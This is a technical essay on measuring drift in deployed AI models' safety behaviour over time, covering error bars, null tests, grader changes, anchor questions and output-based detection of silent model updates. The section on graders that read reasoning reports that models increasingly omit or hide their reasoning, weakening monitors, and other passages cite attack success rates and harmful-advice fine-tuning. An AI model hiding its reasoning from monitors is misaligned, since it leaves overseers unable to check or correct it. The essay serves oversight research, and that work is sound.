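When a question has six paraphrases, the independent unit of evidence is still the question. If a model has become more likely to seek extra resources in one scenario, the change will probably appear in all six versions.

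For each question j, the evaluator takes the share of acceptable answers at the later date, subtracts the share at the earlier date and calls the result dⱼ. With six paraphrases and two samples of each, a question has twelve answers per date. If 11 were acceptable in March and 9 in June, dⱼ is −17 percentage points. The measured change is the average of the dⱼ over all J questions, and its standard error (SE) is

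SE = (standard deviation of the dⱼ) ÷ √J

This calculation compares each question with itself (pairing), so a question that is hard on both dates adds no noise. It also counts all twelve answers to a question as one observation (clustering). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends both steps. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, so 360 answers could carry only as much information as about 120 independent ones.

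Pairing works best when the evaluator also averages several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. For a difference between two models to be statistically significant on this test, it must be about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points with both pairing and averaging. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes clustered standard errors and the number of questions a test needs.

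These formulas are slightly overconfident when there are few questions. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the questions, which is how Kaplan computed intervals, had similar problems. The formulas fail completely when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a system refuses all 35 harmful requests, the usual standard error is zero, which implies that the refusal rate is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 90% to 100%.

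### The null test

In a null test, the evaluator sends the full set of questions twice to an unchanged system and analyses the two samples as if they came from different dates. The true difference is zero regardless of the grader's biases, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the procedure.

Kaplan ran null tests on 40 versions and settings of the two models. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but in either direction, so the differences mostly cancelled out and averaged 0.6 points across all 40. If the 95% intervals are right, about two of the 40 should exclude zero by chance. Two did on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. A single null test would have been much less informative, because even intervals that are far too narrow will often include zero.

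The method comes from earlier work on running models more cheaply. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had a compressed copy of a model draft text and the full model accept or replace each piece under a rule that provably leaves the full model's output distribution unchanged. Any loss of quality therefore had to come from a software fault, and the check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like real effects. Someone testing a deployed system could do something similar by sending the probes through two client programs that should give the same results.

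The first reading needs extra care, because the evaluator will compare every later reading with it. If it happens to be unusually good, later ones will look like declines. When Kaplan's earlier study used one reference answer per prompt, half the variance in each condition's scores was common to all conditions. Averaging two reference answers cut that share to 12%. A monitoring programme should likewise begin with at least two baseline readings.

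Two samples taken minutes apart on one server can understate how much results vary from month to month. Kaplan's readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Repeating the null test on several days and servers gives a more realistic estimate of this variation, though with a hosted model the evaluator cannot be sure that nothing changed between tests.

### How much unchanged models vary

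A model's outputs can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next piece of text. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at this setting and counted the distinct outputs. The number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include harmless changes of wording, so they are weak evidence about behaviour.

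*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) is more relevant to safety because it also compares verdicts. Only 12–58% of replies were identical between runs at temperature zero, since grouping requests differently on the server changes the rounding in the arithmetic. The refusal verdict flipped in 1.0–4.3% of cases, and flips in the two directions almost cancelled out. An evaluator needs a second run to detect this variation, because resampling the questions from a single run cannot reveal it.

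*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found larger differences when it put 876 harmful requests to four models five times each. Depending on the model, the verdict (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 5–12% of the requests at temperature zero and for 13–24% at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes came from the grader. The borderline requests were the unstable ones. Larsen classed 89% of requests for copyrighted material as unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

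In tests of AI agents, the variation between runs is also concentrated in certain questions. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a set of 32 coding tests five times with the same configuration. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 tests passed in some runs and failed in others. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each benchmark for a family of Arabic-language models. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

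The probes should run at the temperature that users get. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier readings, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even add noise. Suppose the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. The answers stop varying between runs, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question more times cannot reduce it.

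The time of day might also matter, since a provider may serve a model differently when demand is high. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a date-stamped version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no trend, but reported daily and weekly cycles that explained 20% of the variance and could move the score by 14 points.

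The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it looks. Each reading averaged ten answers with a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give the readings a variance of about 0.0068, which is almost all of the roughly 0.0069 that the published figures imply. The analysis also tested 87 frequencies at the 5% level and found six significant, when about four would be expected by chance. A shorter test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found GPT-4.1's average performance on one task fairly stable over five days. Still, Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread each reading evenly over whole weeks is easy to follow and protects against any rhythm that does exist.

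### The smallest change a battery can detect

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and a probability of 80%,

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

A measured change is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that size, the measured change would be significant only half the time, because chance lowers the measured value as often as it raises it. For an 80% probability of a significant result, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

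Suppose the dⱼ of a 30-question battery have a standard deviation of 15.6 points. The standard error is 15.6 ÷ √30, or 2.85 points, and the minimum detectable change is 8 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, detecting a change of δ points takes 30 × (8 ÷ δ)² questions.

| Change to detect | Questions needed | Answers per reading, at 12 per question |
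|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 30 | 360 |
| 5 points | 77 | 924 |
| 2 points | 480 | 5,760 |

The machine time for 5,760 answers may be manageable, but writing and checking 480 good questions on one disposition is a lot of work. An evaluator who considers a missed change worse than a false alarm may also want a higher probability of detection. Raising it to 95% increases the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.6 and the number of questions by about two thirds.

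Repeating questions is easier than writing new ones, but it helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, asking each of a test's 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same inputs, no number of repeats would bring it below about 6.6.

The table gives some of Kaplan's results, in percentage points, from comparisons with little or no change. The harmful share is the percentage of bad advice in the model's extra training.

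| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The harmful-request battery is the least precise because it has only 35 questions, each in a single wording. Even in the first row, it would miss a 10-point fall in refusals about half the time. Many safety tests are about this size, and a finding of "no change" from one of them means very little unless the minimum detectable change is reported with it. Misbehaviour that occurs in well under 1% of answers is even harder to track and needs other methods.

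### Known doses

Points on a test battery have no fixed meaning, so a battery with a minimum detectable change of 3 points is not necessarily more sensitive than one with a minimum detectable change of 8. To find out what the points correspond to, the evaluator changes a model by known amounts and measures how much its score changes, much as a laboratory checks its scales with known weights.

Kaplan used the same 6,000 medical questions in every training set and varied the dose by changing only the proportion of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. Kaplan then compared each model with the one trained only on correct advice. In the table, the self-interest columns show the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers. The harmful-advice columns show how often each model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

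| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest: Llama | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning off | Harmful advice: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not run | 0% | 8% | not run |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not run | 0% | 25% | not run |
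| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 53% |

At 75% harmful advice, the same Qwen weights score about 1 point lower with reasoning on and 30 points lower with reasoning off. The battery has a smaller minimum detectable change with reasoning on, 3 points against about 8, but is far less sensitive to this kind of training. Nearly all of Qwen's answers are acceptable when it reasons, which keeps the readings steady but also keeps most of the harmful training from affecting them. An evaluator who compared the two settings by standard error alone would wrongly choose reasoning on.

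Very little reasoning was enough to mask the change. When Kaplan capped it at 256 tokens, the fall at 75% harmful shrank from 21 points to 5, although the model usually hadn't finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to reduce the fall somewhat, but that result is uncertain. The model's written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so as far as Kaplan could tell, it was not hiding bad intentions behind good answers. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again.

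Measurements inside the network support the results obtained with reasoning off. With 75% harmful training data, Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. A shift in an internal reading is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has got worse.

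Fine-tuning affects behaviour even when the data are harmless, so Kaplan used the model fine-tuned on correct advice as the reference. After this training, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the unmodified model's, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. If Kaplan had compared the harmful-advice model with the unmodified one, the whole drop in refusals would have seemed to come from the bad advice. But the right reference depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model needs to compare it with the model it already runs, because its users will experience the total effect.

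Outsiders cannot fine-tune a closed model's weights at will, and Kaplan's attempt to use prompting instead failed. Placing 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, as if Qwen had written them, left its measured self-interest within a point of the level with correct exchanges. Qwen still ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 probes, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. Outsiders could more simply replace a known fraction of the stored answers with bad ones and see whether the grader and the statistics recover that fraction. This checks the measurement but not the system's own sensitivity to change.

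The same dose can also have a different effect in a different setting. Kaplan's earlier study included two cost-saving methods whose harm to quality was known from previous tests. Both were about twice as harmful as predicted, because the study used random sampling and harder problems.

Kaplan's results come from two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the masking effect of reasoning may differ in the leading commercial systems, which are far larger. Fine-tuning on bad advice may not resemble how providers update their products. Most doses had only one training run, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on were run across different servers, though a 3-point server effect cannot explain a 30-point gap. One author wrote the questions, decided which answers were acceptable and checked 20 of the grader's labels by hand, while an AI assistant checked 60. The probes also looked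 like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The procedure is easier to trust than the particular numbers, and another team would need to repeat the reasoning result on a large model before anyone assumed it holds there.

### Dividing the noise between model and grader

To decide how to spend money on improving precision, an evaluator has to know where the noise comes from. Grading the same answers twice measures the variance from the grader. The null test measures the combined variance from the grader and the model's randomness, so subtracting the grader's variance leaves the model's. Any further variance in a real comparison comes from questions whose scores changed by different amounts.

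Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 answers again. In the self-interest comparisons, the grader's inconsistency accounted for 2–16% of the variance and the model's randomness for 73–96%. A perfectly consistent grader would therefore have reduced the standard error by at most 8%, and adding about a fifth more questions would have achieved the same reduction.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied the uncertainty of a single safety score. When three AI graders scored 141 answers from a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements over particular answers for another 17%. This is compatible with Kaplan's result, which concerns a change measured by one fixed grader, where a constant bias largely drops out. Claiming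 that a system is 94% safe therefore requires several graders, while claiming that it has got 5 points worse mostly requires more questions, as long as the grader stays the same.

The percentages also depend on how many answers the evaluator averages. In the comparison at 75% harmful advice with reasoning off, differences between questions made up only 15% of the variance in a single pair of answers. Averaging twelve pairs per question reduces the rest of the variance but not those differences, so they make up roughly two thirds of the variance in the final result. More paraphrases would then add little, and only new questions would help much. However, Wang notes that if the evaluator cares only about these particular questions, the differences between them don't count as noise, and repeated answers are enough. Repeating the same questions may suit an alarm meant only to detect change, but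 it does not justify a claim about the model's self-interest in general.

### Stating a bound when nothing is found

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the system stayed the same. The evaluator should report an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For a measured change d, the bound is approximately

bound = |d| + 1.645 × SE

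The interval is 90% because the claim involves two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large rise and one against a large fall.

Two of Kaplan's comparisons on self-interest show similar falls but have different bounds. With reasoning on, the Qwen model with 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points below its reference, with a bound of 2.9 points. The Llama model with correct advice scored 2.2 points below the unmodified model, with a bound of 8.6 points. Neither change is significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a fall of 5 points, and it does so only with reasoning on.

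Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a test with over 11,000 paired trials would flag even a trivial effect as statistically significant. The paper reports the tightest bound the data support, so that readers can apply their own tolerance. For their null results, Zhang and Yang (2026) similarly state the size of effect the data exclude in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*.

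A claim that a system is "equivalent" or "unchanged" also requires a tolerance chosen in advance, because someone who picks the tolerance after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the system meets. Kaplan's earlier study set its tolerance before the run, but the October study calculated its bounds afterwards. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had declared a numerical tolerance beforehand.

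The evaluator also needs enough questions to reach that tolerance. Singh's formula requires a tolerance of 2.49 standard errors, which is meant to give an unchanged system an 80% chance of passing. The actual chance is only 60%, because the result has to pass both one-sided tests. An 80% chance requires 2.93 standard errors. The battery that detects an 8-point change with 30 questions needs about 84 to show that an unchanged system has stayed within 5 points, slightly more than the 77 it needs to detect a 5-point change.

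## Keeping questions and graders comparable over time

The calculations above assume that both readings use the same questions and grader. This rarely holds over a year or two. Companies replace or withdraw the models that evaluators use as graders, human graders leave, test questions get into training data, and operators rewrite their rules on acceptable answers. Any of these can change the measured rate even if the system stays the same.

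Stored answers are the best protection against unnoticed changes in grading. The answers can't change, so if an evaluator grades last year's answers again and gets a clearly different rate, the grader or its instructions must have changed.

### When a grader model changes or disappears

A change of grader usually causes scores to jump on the day it happens, often in unrelated probes at once. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI models grade 2,377 school essays. Severity shifted in all five comparisons of an older grader with a newer one from the same company, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that made the largest of these switches between two year groups would have thought its pupils' writing had got much worse. Another grader, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable after grading the Portuguese essays but before grading the English ones.

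A newer or larger grader isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 graders of increasing size and successive releases from MiniMax. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a robust gain.

The solution is an overlap period, in which the old and new graders grade the same stored answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers the old grader flags 30, the new one flags 50, and 25 of these are the same. Without the overlap, the chart would have jumped from 3% to 5% on the day of the switch. People can label the 30 answers on which the graders disagree to find out which grader is right. The evaluator can then regrade the whole series with the new grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of one call to a strong grader at $0.00156, so regrading 10,000 short answers would cost about $16.

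Subtracting the average difference between the graders instead of regrading can fail, and Zhang and Yang's study of replaced graders shows why. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals.

| Change of grader | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 39% |
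| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

If a new grader shifts every score by the same amount, subtracting that amount makes the old and new scores comparable. If it ranks the answers differently, no conversion formula can do this, because two answers with the same old score may have different new ones. Zhang and Yang found that a single conversion formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals. Disagreement over individual answers matters for a safety series because it usually counts the answers above a threshold.

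The new Mistral grader had a worse problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments still described each proposal's flaws, so someone who read a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong. The same grader worked normally on code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly fixed its scores on proposals. Evaluators should therefore test a new grader on their own material with their own prompt.

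Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 gradings before switching graders. The evaluator first looks at whether the new grader's scores pile up on one value, and rejects the grader if they do. If the ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the old grader, the old answers need regrading. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing part of their data, but the rule also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of graders.

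An evaluator can keep a grader from being updated or retired by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. But a frozen grader can become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders fine-tuned on older models' answers perform poorly on answers from newer, stronger models. A programme can run a frozen grader for continuity alongside a current one, and have people label a sample of the answers on which the two graders disagree.

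Regularly regrading a fixed reference set of human-labelled answers helps show when a hosted grader has changed without notice. Changes in the system being evaluated can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader has changed. Li tested this by switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of 1,200 answers. With 200 reference answers and one regrading for every five new answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 reference answers and one regrading for every 20 new answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

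A reference set that is too small can also lead the method to identify the wrong cause. When Li made the grader much harsher, scores on the small set showed the change so slowly that the method attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. The answers in the set should resemble those in the series. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on a small reference set built partly from deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but only 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

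### When a constant bias cancels

When a grader makes the same errors at both dates, those errors mostly cancel in a before-and-after comparison. But a grader's errors depend partly on the answers it grades, so even an unchanged grader can make different errors each time.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 4% of answers both before and after a new release, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The old release's bad answers are blatant, so the grader catches 90% of them. The new release tends to refuse politely and then help a little, and the grader catches only 60% of those answers. The measured rate falls from 4.6% to 3.4%, although neither the true rate nor the grader has changed. A reference set of old answers would not reveal the problem, because the grader still handles old answers as well as before. The evaluator has to add human-labelled answers from each new release to the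 set.

A single correction for a change of grader also fails if the size of the shift depends on how good the answer is. One of the two Gemma versions scored weaker proposals higher than the other did and stronger proposals lower, so subtracting the average gap would have made some scores less accurate. Averages are easier to correct than individual labels. In Sunkavalli's study, calibration against human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points, but the graders still disagreed about particular essays.

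### A dated grader that gave opposite results

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had an AI agent try eleven ways of answering, such as solving a problem step by step or citing evidence. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline answer, and the agent moved towards the approaches that won. Liu then measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, using a score where zero means no carry-over and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong.

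In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18, and every run was above 0.7. In June Liu repeated the eight runs with the same protocol and model name, and all eight gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it.

The difference is far too large to be chance variation between runs. But the eight runs in each batch shared the same period, software and supplier, so they amount to one condition in May and one in June, and anything else that changed between the batches could be the cause. Liu had bought access through a reseller, not directly from OpenAI. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment ten more times through a different reseller. The carry-over was strong again, with averages close to May's. If OpenAI had changed the model before the June batch, it would have had to change it back within weeks.

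A fault at the first reseller or in Liu's software seems more likely. The agent chose its approaches at random, so runs should have differed slightly even if the grader had no preferences. One would expect exact zeros if the grader's verdicts never reached the program. The same paper excludes a different GPT-4o result, with zero preference and zero accuracy, as a data artefact. Regrading some of May's answers in June and reading the raw replies would probably have settled the question. Whatever the cause, the case supports Liu's broader warning that a conclusion based on one hosted grader can fail to replicate within weeks.

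### Human graders and the eight-release study

Human graders' standards also shift, as Sunkavalli notes, drawing on a long literature on exam marking. Scores may jump when a new panel takes over, or drift slowly as graders get used to the material. To detect this, the evaluator can mix some old answers into every new batch without telling the graders which they are. Keeping some of the same people on successive panels also helps.

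*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) illustrates why comparability matters. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, half text only and half combining text with an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to their four successors, and people rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings.

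| Family | Models | Attack success rate | Ratings of 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19%, then 27% | 15%, then 13% |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, then 19% | 6%, then 8% |
| Pixtral | 12B, then Large | 62%, then 55% | 53%, then 43% |
| Qwen | VL Plus, then Omni | 39%, then 34% | 31%, then 27% |

The attack success rate rose for the GPT and Claude families and fell for the other two. But this rate nearly matches the share of ratings above 1, so it counts mildly and extremely harmful answers equally. For GPT, the share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while more serious ratings became slightly rarer. Whether GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o on these prompts therefore depends on how harmful an answer must be for the evaluator to count it as a successful attack.

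Raters also disagreed most about the line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. Seventeen people rated the first phase's models, and 12 different people rated the second's. Ford and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual raters, but because nobody served on both panels, the adjustment cannot distinguish a stricter second panel from more harmful models. A uniformly stricter panel could not explain why two families rose and two fell, but it could have added several points to each of the later results. Having the second panel rate a few hundred of the answers the first panel had rated would have shown how large this effect was.

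The style of the answers also changed. Raters marked the answer as a flat refusal in 63% of ratings for GPT-4o, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5, so the second panel had far more content to judge.

Ford and colleagues call their result "alignment drift", but each model took part in only one phase, so the study compares different products. In two of the families, the successor isn't a plain update, since Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. To measure drift within a deployment, the researchers would have had to send the same prompts to GPT-4o again some months later.

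### When the rules change

An operator may also change its definition of acceptable behaviour. Suppose a company decides in June that its chatbot must mention a crisis line whenever a user talks about self-harm. The failure rate was 2% in May under the old rule and is 4% in July under the new one. When the evaluator regrades May's stored answers under the new rule, 5% fail, so the system has improved.

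Even a small change in a grader's instructions can noticeably change its scores. Li told one grader to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. On one of the two datasets, its average scores fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Each record should therefore include the version of the policy that the grader applied, and for a few months after the policy changes, the evaluator should report the rate under both versions. The human-labelled reference set also needs new labels under the new policy, because otherwise a grader that applies the policy correctly will seem to have drifted from the human labels.

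### Questions that leak or become too easy

Probes leak when they end up in a model's training data. The model then does better on those probes than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In a safety test, it may refuse the exact wording it saw in training but comply with a paraphrase.

A direct way to check for memorisation is to give a model the first part of a text and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Sunkavalli did this with the first 150 words of essays and found no sign of memorisation. Most probes are too short for this, so comparing old questions with new ones is usually more practical.

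To prevent leaks, the evaluator should keep most probes private and replace some of them regularly. If a battery has 60 questions and the evaluator replaces ten every quarter, each question stays in use for 18 months and neighbouring versions share 50 questions. Ford and colleagues have published sample prompts and answers online, so anyone who extends their series should report results for published and unpublished prompts separately. The company that hosts the model receives every probe, including the private ones, so the evaluator needs an agreement or account setting that keeps the requests out of training.

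A battery can also become too easy, so that its scores settle near 100%. This leaves little room to show improvement and can hide a gradual decline that begins with harder requests. The evaluator should add harder questions before the scores get that high. A faulty grader can also produce scores that stay flat, as the Mistral case shows, so it is worth having a person check whether the answers are all equally good.

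### Linking two versions of a test

New questions solve both problems but make scores hard to compare, because 90% on an easy test means something different from 90% on a hard one. Exam boards solve this by repeating some questions, called anchor questions, in both versions of a test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends the same for rankings of language models, and gives the example of Hugging Face's public ranking, whose first and second versions used mostly different questions.

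In this example, an evaluator uses 60 questions in March and 60 in June, and 20 of them are the same.

| Questions | Acceptable in March | Acceptable in June |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor questions | 90% | 84% |
| 40 questions asked only in March | 96% | – |
| 40 harder questions asked only in June | – | 70% |
| All 60 questions | 94% | 74.7% |

The overall score fell by 19.3 points, but much of this is because the June test was harder. To separate the two effects, the evaluator estimates how the June system would have done on the March test. Six points can't simply come off every score, because a change that costs six points on a medium question costs fewer on an easy one. The usual method converts each share p to log-odds:

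L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On the anchor questions, L fell from 2.20 to 1.66, a change of −0.54. On the 40 questions asked only in March, L was 3.18, so the June system would have been at about 2.64, which converts back to 93.3%. Its score on the whole March test would have been

(20 × 84% + 40 × 93.3%) ÷ 60 = 90.2%

The system's own decline is therefore about 3.8 points, and the harder questions account for the other 15.5. This version of the method treats all the questions in a group as equally difficult. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind most modern exams, estimates the difficulty of each question separately.

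The anchor questions limit how precise the result can be. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 15.6 points, as in the earlier example, then 20 anchors give a standard error of 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the six-point fall runs from −12.8 to +0.8, so the evaluator can't be sure that the system got worse. Errors also accumulate over successive versions, and after four equally precise links the standard error is twice that of a single link.

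Anchor questions should cover the same topics and range of difficulty as the whole test. Because they stay in use longest, they are also the most likely to leak, which would make a system look better than it is. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes another way to link two versions of a test, which is to have the same test-takers answer both. An evaluator could keep a frozen open-weight model as the shared test-taker. If its score drops from 88% on the March version to 70% on the June version, the June version is harder, at least for that model.

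### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Some graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, because the reasoning can contain evidence missing from the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models questions with misleading hints. A grader that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

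The reasoning that models write down is becoming less reliable as evidence. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of leading models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models can solve harder problems without writing down their working, and they have become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, notes that the institute tested such omissions only under explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often they happen in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also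 expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

This would look like progress in a series whose grader relies on reasoning, because the grader would catch fewer bad answers and the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall even if the system misbehaved as often as before. The same can happen when a provider shows less of the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning, and some Anthropic models left it out by default. The record for each answer should therefore note whether the grader saw the full reasoning, a summary or no reasoning.

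One repair is to grade every answer twice, once with the reasoning visible to the grader and once without. If the misbehaviour rate falls only when the grader sees the reasoning, the reasoning may have become less informative, or the system may have stopped doing the things that only its reasoning revealed. Repeating the hint test on each release can help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator asks each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changes the answer, then counts how often the reasoning mentions the hint when it does. If that share falls from 80% to 50% between two releases, their misbehaviour rates are no longer comparable, and the evaluator should rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as the files the system changed or the messages it sent.

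## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside

Measuring a model with a calibrated battery takes hundreds of graded answers, so it is too expensive to repeat every hour. For a few dollars a year, though, someone with an ordinary account can often tell whether a hosted model has changed at all. This is cheaper because any systematic difference in the output is enough to show a change. The evaluator needs no grader or safety questions, and can use whatever input is shortest and most sensitive, even a single letter.

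An input unrelated to a change can still reveal it, because most changes to a model's weights affect nearly everything it writes. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, then detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

### What the provider's own labels reveal

The easiest check would be to read the provider's metadata. OpenAI's older API returns a short code called system_fingerprint with each reply, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system behind the model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Even the name with the fewest codes, a version dated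 May 2024, returned 37 different ones, and the undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223. An alarm that reacted to every new code would therefore go off too often to be useful. OpenAI's newer API also leaves the field out.

The codes help show which dated version an undated name points to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions, so it almost certainly pointed to the August one.

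Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps the old ones available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that does this, so elsewhere the evaluator has to examine the outputs.

### Comparing full answers

Model equality testing compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can produce the reference set by running the published weights independently. For a closed model, the reference set has to come from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

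Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they match. Let a be the average similarity between answers within the reference set, b the average within the new set, and c the average between one set and the other. The distance between the sets is

D = a + b − 2c

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and D is close to zero. If answers match at 12 of 50 positions within each set but at only 10 of 50 across the sets, D is 4. To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating the process many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 4 or more, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

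Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and 50 tokens per answer. The median probability of detecting typical alterations, such as lower numerical precision or a hidden statistical watermark in the text, was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

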